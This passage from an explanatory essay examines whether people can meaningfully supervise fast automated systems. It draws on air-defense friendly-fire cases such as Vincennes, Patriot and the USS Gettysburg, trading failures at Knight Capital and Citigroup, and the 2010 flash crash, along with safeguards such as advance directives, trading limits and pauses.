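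Crowe has a point about the workload. Rogers was also directing a gun battle, had taken command of other ships, and at one point had to order a turn so sharp that the cruiser heeled over. The careful guard could make 25 judgments in twenty seconds, but only with nothing else to do. Even so, the crew had a correct altitude reading in front of them and told the captain the opposite. Crowe recommended exploring a display that would mark a contact as "ascending" or "descending". He also wanted the most important data on the large screen so that officers would not have to look elsewhere for it.

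### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, including these two. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which gives at least a rough idea of how little time a crew has to act.

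Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself against such a missile, and the crew believed the system. Hawley thinks the crew did what the Army had trained them to do.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, which meant that two settings now determined what would happen:

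| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | Fires unless an operator stops it |

Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, detected no missile there, and locked on to the F/A-18 flying nearby.

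This was mode confusion, the psychologists' term for giving a command that would be right in one mode of a machine while the machine is in another. The director either didn't know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. The commanders' precaution had also changed what the standby switch meant. With the batteries in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready approved it to fire, although the name "ready" suggested a preparatory step.

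An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, saying he had enough evidence by then to see the mistake. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. A person who believes a missile is coming has no reason to abort the interceptor, even if there is time to do so.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

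The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed a second. Both were coming back to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting against missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives this timeline from the Navy's investigation, in Greenwich time:

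| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches strikes on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires two missiles at two returning jets |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile, and someone then calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us" |
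| Until about 23:30 | The officer in charge of the watch gives no order to cease fire |

People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's system for querying transponders had failed several times on the voyage, but the crew on watch did not know it was faulty that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

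Time pressure may explain part of the first shot, since someone who thinks a cruise missile is approaching has good reason to hurry, but it can't explain the minutes that followed. The correct information was available on a voice circuit almost at once, but people either ignored the calls to cease fire or didn't hear them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but never fired on it.

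The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

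Two similar losses followed in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 1 March, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, but The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired. On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). CENTCOM mentions a "highly dynamic" situation after drone and missile attacks, which suggests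 time pressure, but it hasn't said how long anyone had to decide or what they saw. Neither loss is yet good evidence for or against the role of speed.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Trading offers a cleaner test because people at a trading desk don't fear for their lives. A 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened at Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm. Before 1 August 2012, a technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still had an old, unused function, and a new type of order switched it on.

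About an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began emailing staff about an error involving that function. It sent 97 emails, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the old function kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Staff looking for the fault removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function started running on those too.

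Knight lost more than $460 million. The servers were making about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review one at a time, but someone could have cut the servers off from the exchanges. If the loss had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have been about $170,000 a second, so the careful guard's 780 ms would have cost about $130,000. Nearly all of the loss came from the time people spent finding out what was wrong and from a repair based on a wrong guess.

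On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, who was under no deadline, meant to sell $58 million of shares but filled in the order incorrectly and created one for $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, found that the software had listed 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and had let the trader dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader canceled the order about 15 minutes later.

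The trader was fully in the loop, because the order could not go ahead until a person had dismissed the warnings. But people who see many harmless warnings learn to click them away, and a window with hundreds of lines does little to help them find the one that matters. The limits that no one could override prevented far more damage than the trader did.

### What went wrong in each case

The causes fall roughly into five kinds: too little time, false information (such as a wrong identification), failures of vigilance (the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens), mode confusion, and misplaced trust in the equipment. Misplaced trust includes automation bias, which *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes as uncritically going along with the system's recommendation.

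| Case | Time people had | What they believed | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Under 5 minutes | A fighter was descending toward the ship | False information, too little time |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | A missile was attacking the radar | Misplaced trust, false information, too little time |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | About a minute | "Ready" would only prepare the launchers | Mode confusion, false information, too little time |
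| Gettysburg | Almost 5 minutes after the first report of a mistake | Friendly aircraft had all landed | False information, misplaced trust |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | The new software was at fault | Poor vigilance, false diagnosis |
| Citigroup | No deadline to approve, 15 minutes to cancel | The order was for $58 million | Poor vigilance |

A lack of time contributed to at least three of the six failures, all in air defense, but was never the only cause. Classifying the failures by cause is partly a matter of judgment. A reader who accepts Crowe's account would call lack of time the main cause in the Vincennes case, and the Citigroup trader's habit of dismissing warnings could equally be classed as trust in the bank's other safeguards.

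The drift-diffusion model helps explain why extra time often doesn't prevent mistakes. In the earlier examples, the evidence mostly pointed to the right answer, so a more cautious guard made fewer mistakes. False information makes the evidence point mostly to the wrong answer, so the drift *v* becomes negative. When *v* is −2, the formula gives an error rate of 82 percent for the hasty guard and 95 percent for the careful one. Waiting makes the careful guard surer of the wrong answer, and sending the decision faster, by button or neural link, would not correct it.

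Extra time helps if people use it to get better evidence. On the Vincennes, someone could have read the altitude twice and noticed that it was rising. Time pressure makes such checks less likely, so besides causing errors itself, it probably makes the other causes more likely. Crowe wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, and that is surely true of a captain who has five minutes and is also directing a gun battle.

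These six cases also can't show how often people fail because machines act too fast, since someone had a chance to intervene in each of them. A list of this kind leaves out failures where nobody gets that chance, as when a worm infects most of its victims within ten minutes or a rival takes a stale offer in a few microseconds. The six cases do show that people don't reliably catch a machine's mistakes, or their own, even when they have enough time.

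### Can anyone supervise such a machine reliably?

Hawley has come to doubt that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and wrote that in many respects this is "an unreasonable performance expectation". The supervisor has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, keep an up-to-date picture of the situation, and then take over when the situation is most confusing. Automation makes each of these harder. It leaves people with less to do but more indicators to watch, and their skills fade because they rarely use them. They also notice problems later and need longer to understand them.

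Hawley and colleagues describe the arrangement as a Catch-22. An organization automates a task because it thinks the machine will do it better than people, then relies on people to recognize when the machine is wrong. Suppose a system classifies 999 of every 1,000 tracks correctly, and an operator with the careful guard's error rate of 5 percent overrules it whenever they disagree. The operator would catch about one mistake and reverse about 50 correct classifications. Going along with the system is therefore sensible most of the time, so a crew can come to stop checking.

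Hawley's warning deserves some weight because he made it early. He wrote the first version of his paper on automation in air defense in 1992, eleven years before the Patriot accidents, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that happened. This is his own recollection. He also concedes that his field is good at predicting the kind of error but very weak at predicting how many errors will occur or when. Two accidents in 11 engagements are also too few to estimate a reliable failure rate.

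The Army required "positive human control" of these systems throughout. According to Hawley, the Army never clearly defined the phrase, and in practice the requirement could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

From this, Bode and Watts argue more broadly that human control over air defense has become nominal, or in their word "meaningless". They say that in a given engagement, the machine's speed, the complexity of its work and the demands on operators leave people unable to deliberate. In their view, the phrase "human control" has also come to mean less and less over decades, as armed forces have handed one task after another to machines. Each step made a smaller human role look normal, they argue, though no government openly decided that it was acceptable. They want international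 law to enforce their conditions for real control, which include an accurate picture of the situation.

Bode and Watts's description of nominal control fits Patriot in 2003 well. The crews had the formal power to stop the system but lacked the knowledge and habit of using it. The description fits the Vincennes less well, because its captain, Rogers, weighed several pieces of information and made a real decision that was disastrously wrong. A rule against nominal control might have changed how the Army used Patriot, but Rogers would arguably have satisfied it, apart from his mistaken picture of the situation. Bode and Watts do include an accurate picture among their conditions, but nobody in the room knew that his was mistaken, so nobody could have known that the condition wasn't met.

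### Training and design

Hawley would keep automatic modes, which he considers necessary against ballistic missiles. He warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much, and he argues for crews who know from experience when the system tends to be wrong.

That takes a lot of practice. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice with expert feedback, or about two years of full-time work, to reach the lowest level of expertise in any complex activity. Patriot crews had trained mainly on fixed drills. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended exercises with confusing situations and surprises.

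The Army acted on some of this. It added oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions, put situations like those of 2003 into its training, and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, Hawley reported, training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events departed from the script. These results are weak evidence about what thorough training could achieve, because in Hawley's view the Army had never really tried it.

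Better design can prevent some errors without adding to anyone's work. With a trend marker next to the altitude, the Vincennes crew would not have had to compare numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Patriot's controls could have warned the tactical director that a launcher brought to ready would fire by itself. Citigroup could have set a limit that rejected the entire order. But designers can add such safeguards only for mistakes they foresee, and a limit strict enough to stop every error will also stop some legitimate actions, such as a missile battery firing at an unusual but real threat.

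The US Navy has tried both training crews and fixing the system. After the Vincennes shootdown, it spent more than ten years on research and concluded that Aegis crews needed practice in handling ambiguous situations and working as a team. The Gettysburg, which also had Aegis, still fired on friendly aircraft 36 years after that shootdown. According to The War Zone, the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including a transponder problem that affected other ships too, and started 15 training initiatives.

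The team in the Gettysburg accident had trained together too little for the accident to prove that team training fails. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. An official from the group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days for the joint exercise, because they had to rush from item to item and never had time to repeat one that went wrong.

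## Judgment given in advance

The limits blocked $255 billion of the Citigroup order without anyone's attention because the bank had set them before the trader made the mistake. This is judgment in advance, in which a person decides how to handle a class of cases before they arise and a machine carries out the decision. Unlike someone who approves or vetoes a single action as it happens, this person may have months to think and ask for advice, but will never see most of the cases.

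Programming a machine involves this kind of judgment only if someone with authority over such cases decides what the machine should do and knows roughly what will follow. Suppose the archive's owner decides that the fire system may release gas immediately at night if the door log shows an empty room, but must wait for the guard during the day. The owner has weighed the risk of losing the room to fire against the risk of suffocating an archivist. If an installer had left the same night setting on because it was the factory default, the machine would behave identically at night, but nobody would have made that judgment. A machine trained to predict its operator's choices raises a similar problem, because the operator may never have made the choice it predicts.

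*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes the advance control directive, a formal way to give judgment in advance for weapons and other autonomous systems. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt takes three conditions for responsibility from moral philosophy: the person decides freely, knows the circumstances and is capable of acting on the decision. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient has discussed it with experts repeatedly and at length. By that standard, just ticking a box on a settings screen would barely count as a commander's judgment.

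Devitt wants commanders to study fast systems in slowed-down simulations, where they can work through each decision, before they sign a directive. The directive would state the permitted missions, the conditions the system needs, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.

### Limits, criteria and playbooks

In trading, a position limit caps how much a program may hold, and a loss limit stops it once it has lost a set amount. Exchanges set some limits for everyone, such as market-wide pauses after a steep fall. If Knight Capital's losses had built up evenly, a $5 million loss limit that disconnected its servers would have taken effect after about 30 seconds and prevented almost 99 percent of the loss. The limit would have needed a record of trades separate from the faulty function's.

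In air defense, engagement criteria describe what a weapon may fire at, and protected zones mark where it may not fire. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the US Navy, describes a network of ships that share radar data and classify targets by common rules. An operator at one ship's console enters the rules, which use a target's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its replies to transponder queries. Because the rules are shared, a good or bad one affects how every ship in the network classifies targets.

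The Department of Defense also requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get input from the operator. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, notes that the 2023 directive added the limit on area and softened the surrounding text. Testing previously had to "ensure" such behavior, and now it must only provide "sufficient confidence". The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, so these requirements don't apply to automated network defense.

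Security teams write their advance judgments in playbooks, which list a response for each kind of alert. A good playbook lets the machine take reversible actions, which someone can undo later at little cost, and leaves most irreversible ones to people. An invented example might look like this:

| Alert | Machine acts at once | A person decides whether to |
|---|---|---|
| Program reads login secrets on a laptop | Isolates the laptop | Wipe it |
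| Same program runs on the payment server | Blocks the program | Disconnect the server |
| Program encrypts shared files rapidly | Makes the files read-only | Restore an old backup over newer work |

The cost of a mistaken reversible action is roughly

cost = (harm per hour) × (hours until someone undoes it)

If a laptop isolated by mistake costs $100 an hour in lost work and an analyst reconnects it after three hours, the mistake costs $300. A faster analyst would save some of that, but even a slow one can correct the error. If the machine wipes the only copy of someone's work, no analyst can recover it, however quickly they respond.

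The Cipher Brief's opinion writer would also separate actions with contained effects from those that spread, and narrow consequences from broad ones. Isolating one laptop is easy to reverse, but isolating every laptop in a hospital could do permanent harm before anyone reconnects them. Waiting can have irreversible effects too. A ship can't undo a missile hit or call back shells it has fired, so engagement criteria have to settle much more beforehand than a playbook does.

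### Does this keep people in control?

Some defense writers argue that human control belongs mainly in these earlier decisions. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks locates human judgment in authorizing force before a weapon is deployed. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on, and to define human judgment across the whole process of using it. In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

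1. Someone with authority chooses the goals and limits for a class of cases.
2. That person knows roughly what will follow.
3. The machine carries out the choice and adds none of its own.
4. The choice still stands when the machine acts.
5. People therefore control the action, even if nobody sees it happen.

The argument for deciding in advance has considerable merit, though each of its premises can be false. A commander who sets a rule in advance can consult a lawyer, test the rule on hundreds of simulated attacks and change it. The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide and could do none of this.

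A case that nobody foresaw undermines the claim that the person knew what would follow. If The War Zone's account of the USS Jarrett accident is right, the crew had authorized fire at anything the gun classified as a missile, but they hadn't judged what it should do about a friendly ship's decoys.

The Pentagon's requirement to stop or ask wouldn't have prevented this, because the burst was short and close to the ship, well within any sensible limit on time or area. A machine can check a clock or a map much more easily than it can detect that a situation is strange. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95 percent confident it has found an enemy truck when the object is a decoy with cardboard wheels. At that confidence, nothing would prompt the machine to ask for help. Even if it did ask, the answer would often come too late for a gun with a five-second window.

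Better testing can reduce this problem, although testers can only try the situations they think of. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know under what conditions a weapon is most likely to fail.

When two rules conflict, a machine may apply a priority that no one chose. Suppose a ship's system has one rule to fire at any aircraft that flies toward the ship and doesn't respond to warnings, and another never to fire into a civilian air corridor. Iran Air Flight 655 met the conditions of both. Giving the corridor rule priority would spare the airliner but could let an attacker approach through the corridor, while giving the warning rule priority would mean shooting the airliner down. People could choose either ranking in advance, but if nobody does, the outcome may depend on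 which rule the software happens to check first.

Checking *n* rules for conflicts means comparing *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 rules, and three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. When orders conflict, human subordinates can often work out which one their commander would care about more. Devitt therefore expects orders for machines to specify many more options than orders for people, including what the machine should leave alone. In one of Devitt's examples, an uncrewed vessel passes a stranded boat full of its own country's citizens. If the directive doesn't cover rescue, the commander may have to answer for the vessel's failure to help.

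A rule can also stay active after the reason for it is gone. Knight's old function presumably served a purpose when the firm first used it, but by the time it ran again, nobody at Knight wanted what it did.

Devitt cites considerable evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. Judgment given to a machine in advance could fail in the same way. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few well-understood functions, and that it will keep to the agreement. Restricting the machine is a good answer, but its consistency is also a drawback, because a doctor may notice that a directive no longer fits the patient, while a machine keeps following it.

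The Pentagon requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. That works only if someone notices the change, whereas an expiry date applies either way. If a rule has a 5 percent chance each month of becoming unsuitable, it has an 86 percent chance of still being suitable after three months and a 54 percent chance after a year. Automatic expiry makes more sense for permissions to fire or disconnect than for protected zones, because forgetting to renew a permission would usually leave the machine doing less harm.

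The argument therefore works best for narrow classes of cases that people have decided on recently and whose limits the machine can measure. Outside those conditions, it may still identify who is responsible. The Cipher Brief's writer says that when operators can't check a machine's decisions, more of the responsibility falls on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what it could do. But a commander can be fully responsible for a shot that no one could control.

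### Traders with robots of their own

Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, studied people who could trade by hand and through rules set in advance at the same time. In 17 small markets, 137 students in Australia traded a stock over 15 periods of a few minutes each. The stock paid a random dividend after each period, worth 50 cents on average, and was worthless after the last one. Its true value therefore started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period. In markets like this, people usually bid the price far above the true value, producing a bubble.

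In 13 of the markets, students could also launch a simple robot by choosing a price and whether to buy, sell or do both. A "maker" robot kept an offer open at the chosen price, while a "taker" robot waited for someone else's offer to reach that price. Students could keep trading by hand while their robot ran. The researchers expected that choosing a robot would make students think ahead about the stock's true value, which would shrink the bubbles, especially if students couldn't stop the robot once it was running.

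| Robots | Markets | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $1.79 |
| Optional, could be stopped at any time | 7 | $1.72 |
| Optional, ran until the period ended | 3 | $2.09 |
| Penalty for not launching one, ran until the period ended | 3 | $1.61 |

The bubbles were as large as ever, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. At least in this market, having to think ahead did not make people choose good rules.

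Markets with robots also had more flash crashes and surges (sudden price moves within a period), especially in the first period. In one market, students kept stopping and replacing their robots, launching 35 in the first period although only five ran at any one time. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute the early jumps to traders who had not yet settled on similar prices. In their statistical comparison, only the markets that penalized students for not using robots had significantly more jumps than the manual ones. This suggests that the extra jumps came from pushing people to commit before they understood the market, though the evidence comes from just three markets.

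Manual trading seems to have steadied falling prices. A trade that involved a manual order had about a third the odds of being part of a crash. However, small manual orders that triggered a trade were associated with more surges.

Students who used robots did not earn more on average. But in an analysis that accounted for several habits, those who launched more robots earned more, while those who left a larger share of their orders to robots earned less. The researchers conclude that robots paid off when people also traded by hand. The analysis explains only about 9 percent of the variation in earnings, and the researchers acknowledge that skilled traders may be better at both using robots and trading by hand. The students also had time to step in because the robots weren't competing in microseconds, and a high-frequency trader would not have that time.

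### Deciding when the rules no longer fit

The students who could stop their robots did so often. In an average period, students in each of these markets launched robots about 11 times and halted them about 9 times. There is weak evidence that they halted robots more often after periods when the price had been far from the true value. These students were judging whether a rule still suited the market, and no longer judging individual trades. People can do the same for machines much too fast to supervise case by case, provided that the rule does limited damage while they think.

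People need to know what the rule assumes. Devitt proposes that a machine compare what it senses with the conditions in its directive and record any differences. An automatic mode for air defense might assume that transponder queries are working, and could suspend itself if the queries failed a test. On the Gettysburg, the crew on watch didn't know that their transponder queries were faulty. The machine can also leave out what people don't need to see. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that sails by itself through uneventful stretches and hands over to a remote operator when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision.

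A playbook can also require human review after a set number of automated actions. If a company will accept $10,000 in losses from needless isolations and each costs $500, the software could isolate 20 laptops and then ask a manager whether the rule still makes sense. The company also has to decide what the software does until the manager answers. If it stops at 20, a real worm could keep spreading, and if it continues, a faulty rule could shut down the office.

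People can also give up on a good rule too soon. Asparouhova and colleagues open their paper with a warning from the trader E. P. Chan that overriding a model by hand is seldom a good idea, however treacherous the market looks. A rule that is wrong in 5 percent of cases has about a one in four chance of making at least two mistakes in 20 cases, so two mistakes are little reason to drop it. The chance of four or more is under 2 percent. A supervisor could decide beforehand to suspend the rule after four mistakes in 20, and would then have a standard to follow when the losses start to look alarming.

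## Slowing the loop so that people fit into it

A supervisor who suspends a rule after four mistakes doesn't slow the machine down. People could also slow it enough for a person to take part in each decision. The usual objection is that a human step makes a side slower and the faster side wins, so every side has to drop the step or lose to a rival that has.

In trading, the faster side wins the race for a stale offer. But a ship's defenses just have to intercept the missile before it hits, and finishing ten seconds early helps only if the crew can use that time for another shot. Speed also increases the damage from a wrong decision, as it did at Knight Capital.

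A human step slows a side only if the machine must wait for the person and has no time to spare. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, a five-second approval would have made no difference against a single missile, because the first launch could wait almost 14 seconds. A person who changes a trading limit overnight doesn't slow the next day's orders.

Rivals usually won't wait if they have a choice. Suppose two trading firms each decide whether a person should review their program's orders. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

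| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 5 | 0 |
| Firm doesn't review | 8 | 3 |

The firm earns more without reviews whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip them and earn $3 million a year each, although they would each earn $5 million if both reviewed. If an exchange made both firms wait, neither would gain by skipping reviews. Even without such a rule, the firm might keep its reviewer if mistakes in unreviewed orders cost it another $4 million a year. Without reviews it would then earn $4 million or lose $1 million, depending on what its rival does, and reviewing would be more profitable in both cases. The argument that competition drives out human review is therefore strongest where a single mistake does little harm and the first to act takes everything, a description that fits high-frequency trading well but not missile defense.

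### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

During a crash, the Chicago exchange CME once paused trading for five seconds in one of its busiest markets, the one for E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every trade in that market and quotes the timeline from the regulators' report.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Prices were already swinging and buyers were becoming scarce. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume would rise and the program would sell faster.

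High-frequency traders and other intermediaries, who buy to resell soon, took some of the contracts. Together they never held more than about 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest of them responded to prices as they had on the previous three days. Shortly before the pause, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought, and the price fell further. By then the fund's program had sold about 35,000. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

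Stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, then began to trigger one another. CME's executive chairman described the sequence to a Senate subcommittee (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 points pushed the price to 1,060.25, which triggered more stop orders as the price fell to 1,059. At that level another stop order for 150 contracts was triggered, and it took the price to 1,056. The price had fallen 12.75 points, or 1.2 percent, in about half a second.

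At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading. Stop Logic pauses trading when the next stop orders would trade outside a set range, which was 6 points for the E-mini. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the matching engine made no trades. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. The first price was 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had climbed to 1,097.

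Many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but other exchanges didn't, and Duffy believed that orders moved there. Less than two minutes after the New York exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, its shares traded at one cent. Duffy's explanation fits Accenture but not 3M, another of his examples, which by his own times reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

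### What the five seconds were good for

In five seconds, a trader who was already watching the E-mini and had a view of what it was worth could have entered a buy order, but hardly anyone could have found out why the price was falling.

The pause seems mainly to have stopped the chain of stop orders, since the market reopened only 0.75 points above its low and most of the recovery came in the next three minutes. People had time to take part in that recovery, but so did programs that buy futures when they look cheap compared with shares. The fund's program kept selling as the market rose until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the pause evidently didn't lead anyone at the fund to switch it off.

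The pause may not have ended the fall. Duffy told a House subcommittee on 11 May that several firms had started buying at 1,056 and that the price had begun to turn. In his Senate testimony nine days later, he omitted this and emphasized that more stop orders were about to go off. Both accounts could be true, but CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard. According to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, which would fit either account.

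To find out who refilled the order book, researchers would need a record of every order from those five seconds, including whether a person or a program sent it. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on trades but not on orders that never led to a trade. Even a complete record couldn't show what would have happened without the pause.

In the share market, traders did get time to think, and it may have made things worse. Market makers' automated systems had shut themselves off because prices had moved so far, and traders had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they hadn't heard about yet, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). Staying out was sensible for each firm, but the market remained open with fewer buyers. A pause that covers everyone avoids this problem because no one can sell while buyers are deciding what to do.

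### Which safeguards leave time to think

Exchanges and trading firms have several ways of interrupting or slowing automated trading, and the time they give people varies enormously.

| Measure | What it does | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Logic | Pauses one futures contract | 5 to 20 seconds in 2010 |
| Price-band halt | Stops trading in one share | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all US shares | At least 15 minutes |
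| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's orders and blocks new ones | As long as the firm stays out |
| Speed bump | Delays orders | 350 microseconds at the exchange IEX |
| Frequent batch auction | Matches orders in groups | About 0.1 seconds |

A month after the crash, US regulators approved a rule to stop trading in a share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2013 the exchanges began to replace this rule with price bands, known as limit up-limit down. The bands block trades more than a set percentage from the share's recent average price, usually 5 percent for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A single mistaken order therefore can't push the price outside the band, and when a price change lasts,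 the pause gives people time to read the news and call a colleague.

Five minutes may still be too short for a complicated event. An advisory committee to the US regulators thought CME's five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

A kill switch lets people act before they understand the problem. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, cutting off its servers two minutes after the faulty orders began would have limited the loss to about $20 million, and the staff could then have looked for the fault without hurrying. But a firm that uses the switch can't sell what it already holds, and a market maker that uses it during a crash removes buy orders from a falling market.

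Speed bumps and batch auctions are designed for trading between machines. IEX's speed bump, for example, is about 600 times shorter than a simple human reaction. A speed bump that delays only orders that would trade against a posted price gives the market maker time to cancel that price if it is stale. If the speed bump delayed every message equally, the same firm would still come first.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and one firm is 10 microseconds faster than its rival. The extra speed helps only if news arrives so late in the interval that the faster firm can still get an order in and its rival can't, which is true of about one news event in 10,000. The rest of the time, both orders go into the same auction, where the firms must outbid each other. In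 the earlier example of a fund worth $500.10 and a stale offer at $500.01, their bids would push the price up toward $500.10, leaving little profit for either.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs which eliminate latency arbitrage, such as these auctions, would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent. They divide the cost of latency arbitrage, 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, by the average trading cost of just over 3 basis points. An investor who trades $10 million of shares would save about $530 of a little over $3,000 in trading costs. The estimate is based on London share trading in 2015 and assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving. Investors would save this money without any person taking part in the auctions, which would usually end before anyone could react to the news.

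### Slower robots in the laboratory

A market slow enough for people might also work better. For *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues ran seven 20-minute trading sessions at the University of Bristol in 2011, each with six students and six robots. The robots acted every 0.1 seconds in three sessions and every 10 seconds in the other four. Every buyer had a highest price they could pay and every seller a lowest price they could accept, so the researchers could calculate how much profit each trader would have made if everyone had traded at the ideal price. Efficiency is the average share of that profit that traders actually made.

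| Robots wake every | Robots' efficiency | Students' efficiency | Market's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 96.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% |

Slowing the robots did not significantly change their own results, but the students did considerably better and prices stayed closer to the ideal price. Cartlidge and colleagues suggest that students could take the slow robots' offers into account, whereas the fast robots' offers either confused them or disappeared too quickly to matter.

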